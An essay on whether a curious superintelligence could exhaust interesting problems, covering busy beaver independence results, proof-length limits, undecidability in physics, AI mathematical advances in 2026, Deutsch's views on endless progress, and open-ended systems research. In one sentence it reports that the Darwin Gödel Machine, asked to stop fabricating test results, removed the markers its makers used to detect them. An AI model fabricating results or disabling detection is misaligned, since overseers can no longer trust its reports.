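*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* reports that others had cut the number to 432 by August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four new machines lowered it to 335, 254, 230 and then 215, and AI models helped find or check the last three. So if ZFC is consistent and proves nothing false about halting, it can't determine BB(215) or any later value. It can determine BB(5), so the first value it can't determine is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215).

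Aaronson once conjectured that ZFC cannot determine the Busy Beaver number for 20-state machines. In the comments on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he said he had no idea where the limit was but thought he should lower his guess.

The limit depends on the axioms. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on news of a 192-state machine, found with AI on 16 November, that halts only if an alternative set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. The machine doesn't break the record for ZFC, a stronger theory that can prove it never halts. An agent could strengthen ZFC with an axiom asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist, but BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that would still be undecided.

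Some undecided statements may have no answer. ZFC can't settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, and some mathematicians doubt that there is a fact to discover. That view is much harder to take of BB(215), since a particular machine either halts at some step or never does. An agent curious about busy beaver numbers would always have another definite value to look for.

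### Proofs too long for the universe

The agent's physical resources limit how many of those values it can find. If dark energy is constant and each proof requires at least one irreversible operation, the agent can complete fewer than $10^{123}$ proofs. If dark energy weakens, Dyson's scheme could give the agent endless time to think, but its memory would still be finite, so it could write down only finitely many different statements.

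The agent could not even answer every short question, because some short theorems have no reasonably short proof.

1. Suppose some computable function $f$ limited the length of proofs, so that every theorem with $n$ symbols had a proof with at most $f(n)$ symbols.
2. A computer could then find out whether any statement was provable. It would calculate $f(n)$, write out every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them proved the statement. If none did, the statement would have no proof.
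3. That would also give a test for halting. If a program halts, ZFC can prove it, because the record of the program's run is a proof. If the program never halts, ZFC can't prove that it does, assuming that it proves nothing false. So the program halts exactly when "this program halts" is provable, and Turing showed that no test can settle this for every program.

Therefore no such function exists. This rules out $2^n$, towers of exponents, and any other limit that a program could calculate. Infinitely many theorems must break each of these limits, because if only finitely many did, we could raise the limit to cover them and it would still be computable.

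Proving that a machine halts after a very long run doesn't necessarily take a long proof, because researchers can often prove rules that skip over vast numbers of steps at once. For example, mxdys proved the short statement "this machine halts" for the record six-state machine, even though a log of its run would never fit in the universe.

A statement about its own proofs is a better example. Gödel's methods make it possible to write an arithmetical statement that amounts to this:

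> ZFC has no proof of this statement with fewer than $10^{200}$ symbols.

One short statement with a very long proof is "This statement has no proof in ZFC with fewer than $10^{200}$ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and checking the proof within ZFC would prove its negation, making ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the statement is true. It can also be proved in ZFC, by checking every string with fewer than $10^{200}$ symbols and verifying that none is a proof of it. Its shortest proof therefore has at least $10^{200}$ symbols, far more than the $10^{123}$ bits that limit an agent's records if dark energy is constant.

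Yet the last paragraph showed in a few sentences that the statement is true, because it assumed that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself can't prove. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. An agent might therefore reach many theorems by adopting new axioms it had reason to trust. But the three-step argument also applies to the stronger system, so some of its short theorems would still have proofs too long to fit in the universe.

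An answer can also fit easily in the agent's memory and still be unusable. Suppose someone told the agent how many of the million shortest programs halt, a number that takes only about 20 bits to store. The agent could run all million programs side by side until that many had halted, and it would then know that the rest never will. But some of the programs may take so long to halt that the agent would run out of energy first.

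An agent that failed to find a proof often couldn't tell why. The statement might be false, undecidable, or provable only by a proof too long to fit in the universe. Mathematics therefore offers endless questions to an agent with limited resources, though this doesn't settle how many of them the agent would find dull.

### Does physics inherit the endlessness of mathematics?

In a 2002 lecture, Stephen Hawking used Gödel's theorem to argue that physics will never end either. As an example, he asked whether an even number of wooden blocks can always be divided into two heaps, neither of which can be arranged as a rectangle with more than one row. This is a physical version of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. His main argument was that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe, so a physical theory refers to itself,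 as Gödel's undecided statement does. He therefore expected it to be either inconsistent or incomplete.

Freeman Dyson argued in *The New York Review of Books* in 2004 that physics is inexhaustible. He reasoned that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that includes the rules for doing mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. The logician Solomon Feferman replied in the same magazine that the conclusion doesn't follow. A physical theory that includes arithmetic will leave some arithmetical statements undecided, but that doesn't mean any law of nature is missing.

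The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows why Feferman is right. It takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives only if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life only if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns in the game, so no method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. A physicist living on the grid could know all the laws of that world and still have endless questions about what they imply.

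So Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect an endless supply of laws, but it does show that the consequences of known laws can be undecidable. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf found a case much closer to real materials than Conway's grid. They proved that no method can tell, for every material, whether it has a spectral gap. A material has a spectral gap if raising it from its lowest energy state takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the sample. For the proof, they designed imaginary materials made of flat grids of quantum particles that affect only their neighbours. Whether such a material has a gap depends on whether a Turing machine halts.

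The proof concerns grids of infinite size. For any finite grid, a large enough computer could calculate the energy levels. Cubitt and his colleagues warned that small samples may give no hint of how larger ones will behave, so an agent couldn't just extrapolate. But an agent with a finite accessible universe will only meet finite samples. Similarly, an agent can check every way of dividing a particular pile of Hawking's blocks. Checking can't settle the question about all possible piles, but a finite universe doesn't contain infinitely many piles.

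If a finite system has computable laws, an agent could in principle calculate the answer to any question about what happens in it by a given time. The agent might lack the energy to finish the calculation, as with the search through every Go position. Only questions about infinite systems or an endless future can be undecidable, and those questions are already mathematical.

### What AI solved in 2026

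Events in 2026 showed how quickly a stock of mathematical problems can shrink. The most famous problem solved that year was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture implying that the distribution of prime numbers never strays far from a known average pattern. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with its AI system, Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that it had passed Lean's official checks by the next day.

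The proof also turned hundreds of other results into theorems, because mathematicians had already proved that those results followed from the hypothesis. For Yates, it was like waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window had vanished.

Five days after the announcement, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared, less than 1/200 the length of the first. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's checks also confirmed this version. The first proof anyone finds can therefore be far longer than the shortest one. Both versions are tiny compared with $10^{200}$ symbols.

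OpenAI had already released a much larger collection in October. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. The computer scientist William Gasarch describes one in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026). The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was at least four and at most seven. Aubrey de Grey raised the minimum to five in 2018, with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model raised it to six. Its approach was entirely different from the search for a bigger network that Gasarch had assumed.

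This result leaves open whether the plane needs six colours or seven, but AI has settled other questions. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls expecting in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture, about how well computers can approximate the solutions to certain hard problems, would take another 10 to 20 years to settle, but it took seven months.

If the list of 4,000 problems never grew and later models kept making the same progress, eleven releases of this size would finish it. A superintelligence might finish it within hours. But the list contains only problems that people have posed, so solving them all wouldn't exhaust mathematics. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, points out in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that a computer could produce open problems without limit by writing out every mathematical proposition in alphabetical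 order. He uses this to argue that mathematicians want more than a supply of problems and proofs.

### The end of human mathematics

Many mathematicians reacted to these results with grief. They feared that human mathematicians would lose their role, though some of what they wrote sounds like a prediction that mathematics is about to run out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes one warning that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years", and reports that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

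Such fears usually assume there will be too much mathematics for people to follow. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers worries about a future with no community of human experts, and imagines that mathematicians might "make a selection from a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write books about it.

The distinction disappears if we define mathematics as something people do. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) takes this view and argues that machines could no more do all of mathematics than they could do all of the dancing. On that definition, mathematics would end if people stopped doing it, even if many theorems were still unproved. The definition is reasonable for a human culture, but an agent that wanted to know whether Antihydra halts would still have that question to answer.

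In *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?* (2026), the AI researcher Szegedy compares AI's effect on mathematics to leaving school. He had spent much of his youth preparing for mathematics competitions, and after his final exams he was miserable for days because there would be no more competitions. He pictures mathematics as an endless, unmapped wilderness. Conjectures are rocks that explorers climb mainly to test their tools, and AI is an aeroplane that will soon be able to land on any of them. He also predicts satellites that will map the whole terrain. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a complete map would show which programs halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

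Others also expect mathematics to grow. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes a "rapidly expanding mathematical landscape" for people to explore with AI. Litt expects an explosion of mathematics, although he thinks human understanding, and possibly mathematical progress, could stall if universities don't adapt. These forecasts cover the coming years and come mostly from arguments about jobs and institutions, so we can't infer much from them about a billion years of work by a superintelligence. But even in Litt's gloomier scenario, plenty of questions remain that people fail to pursue.

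Writers disagree more about who will ask the questions. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, argues in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026) that great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, and that human imagination supplies them. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect mathematicians to go on choosing questions, but allow that AI may eventually choose them better. Litt goes further and imagines a machine that asks many fundamental questions of its own. A terminally curious superintelligence would have its own reasons to ask questions, so human imagination doesn't seem essential for supplying them.

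Wolfram's view of the supply of mathematics is close to what Turing's theorem suggests. In Wolfram Science's *Implications for the Future of Mathematics*, he writes that raw computation goes on forever and keeps generating "irreducible surprises", results that can only be found by running the computation. But he doesn't think mathematicians have met many of them. In a talk described by the University of Oxford, he said that mathematics has followed narrow paths where its methods work, and that anyone asking questions at random would soon run into undecidable ones. The Busy Beaver researchers left those paths by studying every small machine in turn, and they were already stuck on Antihydra at six states.

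## Whether new problems can be created without end

Some problems, such as whether a particular Turing machine halts, would exist even if nobody asked about them, but many others exist only because someone solved an earlier problem. For example, the physicist David Deutsch points out in Harris's podcast interview *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) that nobody had to stop clothes from rotting until people had invented clothes. Deutsch argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that solutions always bring new problems, so progress has no natural end. If he is right, a curious agent would never run out of problems, though it could still run out of energy.

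### Deutsch's argument

At the end of a TED talk, Deutsch (2005) suggested two sentences for carving on stone tablets: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble".

David Deutsch thinks problems are inevitable because all human knowledge contains mistakes. Two theories can contradict each other, but reality can't contradict itself, so a contradiction means at least one theory is wrong. (This comes from extracts in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on the book.) A better theory then lets people notice conflicts they couldn't have described before. For example, physicists couldn't ask how to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics until they had both. When Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether physics has a final theory, Deutsch said no, and guessed that deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems.

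Deutsch's claim that new problems can be created without end is only a guess, much like Rescher's view that every answer raises a new question. Some subjects do come to an end. Once people had worked out perfect play in noughts and crosses, the question of how to win was closed. Deutsch needs only some subject to stay open, and mathematics does, because no method settles every question about which programs halt. But according to Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he makes the same claim about philosophy, art, politics and ethics, which no theorem covers.

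Deutsch calls a problem "soluble" if the right knowledge would solve it. He argues that someone who knows how can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid. If something were impossible no matter what anyone knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and so a consequence of its laws.

Harris worried that this was true only by definition. He imagined two surgeons on an island where everything is as soft as cheese. They know exactly how to remove a friend's appendix, but they have nothing to cut with. Deutsch agreed that no knowledge might be able to save the friend, and counted this as a limit the laws of physics impose on people in that place at that time.

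This reply makes the principle a much weaker argument for endless progress. What the laws allow depends on the time and materials available. If the accessible universe allows only $10^{120}$ irreversible operations, then the laws forbid making infinitely many discoveries that each need at least one. So we need cosmology, rather than Deutsch's principle, to work out whether progress could be endless.

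In his TED talk, Deutsch imagines a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system, which he says contains a million tons of matter. He argues that this is enough to build a space station whose scientists could create an open-ended stream of knowledge. Converting all of it into energy would give them about $9\times10^{25}$ joules. That is enough to erase about $3.5\times10^{48}$ bits at the sky's current temperature, or $3.5\times10^{78}$ if they waited for the sky to cool to the temperature of the horizon. They could collect more hydrogen from outside the cube, but only until they reached the limit for the whole accessible region. The stream of knowledge would then stop, even though the scientists would not have run out of problems.

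### What Deutsch says about a finite universe

Deutsch has suggested several ways around this limit. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he adopted Frank Tipler's idea of a universe that collapses in a particular way. The collapse would release more and more energy, so a computer could keep speeding up. If its first step took a second and each later step took half as long as the one before, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds.

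The difficulty is that after 140 steps, each new one would take less than $10^{-42}$ seconds. *Realism and infinity*, a critical blog post about Deutsch's later book, objects that computation would have to stop around this scale, because space, time and matter are not infinitely divisible. In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answered this kind of objection by telling Patel that physicists know their theories break down at about $10^{-42}$ seconds, but have no argument that nothing happens on shorter timescales. He's right that nobody knows, but an agent that needs infinitely many steps also needs physics to permit them, and ignorance about short timescales is no reason to think it does.

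The discovery of cosmic acceleration, a year after Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* appeared, made a collapse of the universe look much less likely. Horgan writes in the Scientific American article *Can Science Survive the Death of the Universe?* that Deutsch has since suggested harnessing dark energy so that people can keep creating knowledge forever. Nobody knows how to do this, and it may be impossible if dark energy is a cosmological constant. Freeman Dyson told Horgan that his own 1979 paper, which proposed a scheme for endless thought, was "obsolete" because of the acceleration, and he declined to speculate further until the evidence was clearer.

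Patel asked Deutsch whether a finite amount of matter would limit the growth of knowledge. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about every ten years, so it makes little sense to rely on today's theory for the distant future. He guessed that there are no such limits, but said his worldview would hold even if there were, because people would still choose whether to use a finite supply of matter for mathematics, music or something nobody has invented yet. He said that even if physical limits eventually stopped them, everything up to then would have been worthwhile.

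His point about cosmology is reasonable, but a new theory could shrink the budget as easily as enlarge it. His second reply concedes most of what the case for limits requires. On this view, an agent in a finite universe never completes its knowledge and stops because it has run out of means. A line from the book, quoted in The Marginalian (2011), fits this reading. It describes progress as having "no necessary end", which is a weaker claim than saying that progress will never end.

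### Horgan's criticism

Horgan gave the book an enthusiastic review in 2011, then called its central hope delusional in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He argues that science is running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. For the cognitive limit, he cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggests that some parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Horgan adds that evolution shaped our brains for reproducing, so we have no reason to expect them to understand everything. He thinks quantum mechanics already shows the problem, because physicists accept it for its accurate predictions even though hardly any of them can make sense of it.

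Deutsch answers that every general-purpose computer can run the same programs, given enough memory and time. If an alien's explanation needed more memory than a human brain has, people could add memory, as they have been doing since they invented writing. He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge needed to learn language, if a surgeon could somehow put it there.

This answers Rees's comparison on whether a mind could run a program, but it is less convincing on whether the mind could find that program. Even if a chimpanzee's brain has room for a program that would let it learn language, no chimpanzee will write one. A superintelligence could likewise be able to follow every explanation and still never think of some of them. Deutsch also explicitly excludes limits on memory and speed from his claim, and a finite universe restricts both.

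The economic limit matters less here because Horgan and Deutsch both attribute the stall in physics to human institutions. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, Horgan (2025) blames taxpayers who won't pay for giant accelerators. Deutsch told Patel that academic culture is at fault, and that without it physicists might have invented quantum computers in the 1930s.

Patel also raised the mysteries that Horgan considers permanent, such as consciousness and why anything exists at all. Deutsch doesn't claim he can prove that they are soluble. He asks anyone who calls a problem insoluble to explain why, as mathematicians can when they prove that a question is undecidable. Even if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, he argues, physicists could write the function down and study its properties, though they couldn't always calculate its value. This seems right, and it means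 a curious agent could keep studying the function indefinitely.

By 2021, Horgan was writing that his hope that science is infinite increasingly outweighed his fear that it isn't, but his February 2026 essay is gloomy again.

### The problem of how to think

Kaarel Hänni's *thinking (ever better) will continue* (2025) argues that "How should one think?" is an infinite problem, because it is always possible to think much better. Hänni finds a common picture of the far future very unnatural. In that picture, a civilization thinks hard, works out ethics and makes itself as intelligent as it can, then stops thinking and enjoys the results, perhaps by filling the universe with whatever it has decided is best. Hänni adds that advanced minds would probably spend most of their time on intellectual projects and enjoy them, so there would be no separate period of enjoyment to move on to.

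The argument depends on almost nothing in physics, because Hänni excludes the heat death of the universe, the distant state in which no usable energy remains, in a footnote. Hänni also allows that growth in intelligence might come in a burst and then slow down. Another footnote gives a suggested estimate that the end of thinking is more than $10^{10}$ years away at the 2024 rate of thinking. An agent that thought a million times faster than everyone in 2024 combined would do $10^{10}$ years' worth of that thinking in 10,000 years.

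In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, which gives some support to the idea that there is always a better way to think. For every program that solves such a problem, another is vastly faster on all but finitely many inputs. But Blum's problems are artificial, and an agent in a finite universe will encounter only finitely many inputs, so it might never reach the ones on which the second program is faster.

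Finite memory causes a more general difficulty. A memory of $n$ bits can hold at most $2^n$ different programs. By any fixed standard, such as how many problems on a certain list a program solves within a year, at least one of them is the best. So "how should one think?" has a final answer for an agent that can't keep adding memory. But an agent that computes irreversibly doesn't have the energy to test even every 400-bit program. Hänni's conclusion still holds in practice, because the agent would still be improving its methods when the energy ran out.

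### What counts as open-ended

These arguments all concern a process that keeps producing new things. Random noise does that too, so a useful definition of open-endedness has to exclude it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that depends on the observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$.

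The system is novel if, however many artifacts the observer has seen, there is always a harder one to come. For every $t$ and every $T>t$, some later $T'$ satisfies

$$\ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T).$$

It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always helps. Whenever $t<t'<T$,

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T).$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. For example, an endless textbook would be open-ended if a reader who had finished chapter $t$ made $T-t$ mistakes in guessing what a later chapter $T$ contains. The book would be novel because chapters further ahead are harder to guess, and learnable because reading more always reduces the number of mistakes about any given later chapter.

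A television showing static isn't novel, because once the observer has learned the odds, later frames are no harder to predict, on average, than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

The definition makes open-endedness relative to the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace sees nothing new. A superintelligence would often be in the alien's position, so it could exhaust systems that humans would find open-ended.

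A learner who forgets can also stop learning long before the material runs out. Someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will get little from an article on the chain rule.

The condition for learnability is too strict if taken literally, because it requires every artifact to help with every later one. Science would fail it if even one discovery, such as a new beetle, were irrelevant to a later one. Hughes and colleagues apply the condition more loosely to their own examples. They also distinguish systems that remain open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only up to some time limit. A finite deterministic system can only belong to the second group, because it eventually repeats. An observer that could remember a whole loop would then predict everything and find nothing novel,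 while one that couldn't would be like the forgetful reader.

### How a part can outlast its own limit

A part of a finite system can go longer without repeating than it could by itself. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* using cellular automata, in this case rings of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns and a rule must give an output for each, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules.

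A ring of $w$ cells has $2^w$ states. If it is isolated and follows one fixed rule, it must start repeating within $2^w$ steps, like a closed mind with $w$ bits of memory. Adams and colleagues say that a part of a system shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules it follows, take more than $2^w$ steps to repeat. It shows innovation if no isolated ring of the same size could produce its history of states under any fixed rule. They count a part as open-ended if it shows both.

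The ring they call the organism can exceed the limit because its rule changes. Under a fixed rule, a state always has the same successor. If the rule changes, a ring can return to an old state and then move to a different successor.

They tried three ways of changing the rule:

- In the self-referring design, the new rule depends on the organism's state, its current rule and the state of a second ring, the environment. For each pattern of three cells found in the organism, the rule's output for that pattern flips if the pattern is at least as common there as in the environment.
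- In the externally driven design, an eight-cell environment dictates the rule. Its eight cells are read directly as the eight outputs.
- In the noise-driven design, each output has a 50% chance of flipping at every step.

In all three designs, the environment affects the organism but not the reverse. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Cells in organism | Isolated, fixed rule | Self-referring, environment of equal size | Self-referring, environment 2.5 times as large | Externally driven | Noise-driven |
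|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Innovation was common, appearing in more than 99% of the externally driven and noise-driven runs and in between 30% and more than 99% of the self-referring runs, depending on size. Outlasting the limit was much rarer. In the externally driven and noise-driven designs, it became rarer as the organism grew, and Adams and colleagues found no cases with eight cells.

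They conclude that the self-referring design is the best, because its success rate holds up as the organism grows and rises with a larger environment. The figures support the claim about environment size better than the claim about organism size. When the environment is the same size as the organism, the rate drops from 3.41% at five cells to 0.03% at six. With the larger environment, it falls from about 28% to about 5%. The self-referring design also did worse than the externally driven one for small organisms when both had environments of the same size. A four-cell organism with an eight-cell environment was open-ended in 2.94% of self-referring runs and 11.54% of externally driven ones. The clearest result is that larger environments help. For a four-cell self-referring organism, the rate rises from zero with a two-cell environment to 9.65% with a ten-cell one.

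In all the noise-driven runs, the whole ring ended up flickering at random between all 0s and all 1s. A ring can't escape this pattern, because when every cell holds the same value, any rule gives them all the same new value. Random surroundings kept the rule changing forever, but the organism's behaviour soon stopped being interesting.

### A universe with no surroundings

"Unbounded" overstates what these rings do. A four-cell ring has a limit of 16 steps, so it counts as unbounded if it first repeats after 17. With a ten-cell environment, the whole system has $2^4\times2^8\times2^{10}$, or about 4.2 million, possible combinations of states and rule. The ring can run well past 16 steps without repeating, but the whole system, including the ring, repeats after at most 4.2 million steps.

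Adams and colleagues accept this, and say that only part of a system can be open-ended in their sense. A universe with nothing outside it is already isolated, so it can't go longer without repeating than its isolated version would. If it is also finite and deterministic, it must eventually repeat.

*The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (Adams, 2021) describes a follow-up in which two three-cell rings could both change their rules. When the states of the two rings together determined the next rule, neither ring outlasted its limit. When the states used to determine the rule were instead selected at random at each step, open-ended histories appeared, with randomness taking the place of an outside world.

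A superintelligence's surroundings are the rest of the accessible universe. If the agent has $n$ bits of memory and its surroundings have $m$, the limit on how long it can go without repeating itself rises from $2^n$ steps to $2^{n+m}$. The higher limit would matter only to an agent that computed reversibly, because one that computes irreversibly runs out of energy long before it runs out of states.

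Such an agent couldn't raise the limit further by rearranging things. If it turned its surroundings into extra memory, $n$ would grow and $m$ would shrink by the same amount. If it split into a community of minds that surprise one another, each member could go on for longer than it could alone, but the community as a whole would have the same limit. The accessible universe isn't perfectly sealed, since faint radiation keeps arriving from the horizon. But this radiation is random, so it could keep an agent from repeating itself without giving it anything to learn.

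### Machines built to keep inventing

Researchers have tried for decades to build open-ended systems. In 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a world of small computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions. Parasites soon evolved that needed only 45 instructions because they used their neighbours' copying code. Other programs then evolved that resisted the parasites or exploited them. After this burst, the changes became minor.

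In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared two artificial worlds with the fossil record. They measured how much new, lasting adaptation each produced, and found continuing growth only in the fossil record. Alastair Channon later built an artificial world called Geb that passed a version of their test, so artificial systems can show such growth too. But the test counts adaptations that persist and doesn't show whether anyone would find them interesting.

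POET, released by Uber's AI lab in 2019, generates problems as well as solutions. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses while creating new courses by altering old ones. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tries walkers from one course on others. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained only on those courses could not. The solution to one problem had become a way to reach another, much as Deutsch describes. But the original version could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it eventually produced few new challenges. In 2020, the team gave it a way to generate more varied terrain, and the improved version was still producing and solving new courses when the run ended.

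Google DeepMind's AdA learned from 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Hughes and colleagues report that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited range of tasks and the limited size of its neural network. AlphaGo, the company's Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended for human observers, though only within one game. If such a program ever reached perfect play, it would have no better strategies left to find.

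Newer systems use language models to suggest changes. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models rewrite programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs go back to the models as starting points for the next round. Its best-known discovery was a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

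The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including weaker ones, because any of them may later lead to a better one. After 80 rounds of changes, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Versions of the system that couldn't use the archive or couldn't improve their own ability to make changes did worse. When its makers asked one agent to stop inventing the results of tests it hadn't run, it removed the markers they were using to detect the invented results.

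Ordinary coding agents have since passed 50% on SWE-bench. More importantly for Deutsch's argument, people chose the problems and the scoring for both systems, and SWE-bench scores cannot exceed 100%. These systems are good evidence that machines can keep finding solutions, but they provide little evidence about whether machines can keep finding worthwhile problems.

### Models that feed on their own output

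Without outside problems or tests, the results are worse. Arend Hintze and colleagues, in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), connected two AI models in a loop. One drew a picture from a description, the other described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description. They ran the loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven settings for how random the descriptions were. Whatever the starting point, the pictures drifted toward 12 common themes, including stormy lighthouses, city nights and grand interiors. Neither greater randomness nor swapping in other models prevented this.

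Training models on their own output can do more lasting damage. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a language model on text from the previous one, rare material disappeared first and the text eventually degenerated. One passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. Keeping 10% of the original human text in the training data made the decline much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that adding each generation's output to the original data, instead of replacing that data, could prevent collapse.

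A superintelligence thinking by itself might not end up with lighthouses and jackrabbits. The models in Hintze's loop couldn't learn from earlier rounds and weren't trying to find anything new, whereas an agent that wanted novelty could notice that it kept drawing lighthouses and draw something else. The plateaus of Tierra, POET and AdA are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, because all three ran in worlds that were tiny compared with even one planet. On the other hand, systems that were still inventing when a run ended can't show that invention lasts forever, because every experiment stops.

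AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, also learned from its own output, and it improved by playing Go only against itself, without any human games. It had an outside check, because the rules of Go determine who won, whatever the program expects. Hintze's pair of models had no such check, so their habits could build up from round to round. A superintelligence would have one in mathematics, where a computer can verify its proofs, and another in physics, where experiments can prove it wrong. If it invented games or composed music for itself, it would have only its own taste to judge whether each new one was worth having.

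## Whether what remains would still be interesting

Making something new is easy. Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that holds every possible book of a certain size. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters per line, and the alphabet has 25 symbols. That gives $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ different books, a number more than 1.8 million digits long. Nearly all of them are gibberish. Only about one in $10^{25}$ opens with "to be or not to be", and most of those turn to gibberish immediately afterwards. The library also holds every great novel that fits in one volume, along with 31 million copies of each that have one wrong character and about 500 trillion that have two.

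A few lines of code could print the whole library, given enough time and paper. The library therefore has a very short description, although describing a typical book in it takes about six million bits. The program does not pick out the books worth reading, which is the hard part.

The digits of pi are a similar case. If they behave like random digits, as they appear to, they contain every book in Borges's library, encoded as digits. But the position of a given book would usually be a number about as long as the book, so stating the position would take about as much information as writing out the book.

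An agent satisfied by any new fact could keep collecting digits until its energy ran out. Most curious people are more selective, and Schmidhuber's compression reward would give nothing for the digits or the gibberish. Like Schmidhuber, the essay *god mode is boring musings on interestingness* uses music to show what curious people want, which is something between a nursery rhyme and the screech of a dial-up modem. Radiohead's song "Creep" has a B major chord that doesn't belong to its key, and the chord works because the rest of the progression has led the listener to expect something else. Someone who had never heard a song would miss the effect. Interest therefore depends on the mind as well as the object, so an agent could lose interest even with plenty of new things left to find.

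### A limited number of short truths

The argument that interest would run out first begins by counting. There are 2 strings of one bit, 4 of two bits, 8 of three, and so on, so the number of strings shorter than $n$ bits is

$$2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-2.$$

Suppose a discovery interests the agent only if it explains a lot and can be stated in fewer than some fixed number of bits. There are finitely many such discoveries, and the agent can make each only once. After the last one, every remaining truth is too long or explains too little to interest the agent.

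The essay *ω*, which draws on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, describes how this happens to a field. A theory has to be simpler than the facts it explains, or it explains nothing. Researchers eventually use up the elegant patterns, then the less elegant ones, and are left with a pile of data. (They may not find them in that order, since it can take many messy cases before anyone sees the elegant theorem.)

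The solution to Connect Four, which James Allen and Victor Allis found independently in 1988, runs from general strategies to particular details. Players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row. One basic strategy is to threaten two wins at once, because the opponent can block only one. Another is to leave a column alone if the opponent will eventually have to play there and let you win. A few subtler strategies follow, then special cases, and the last details are more or less a list.

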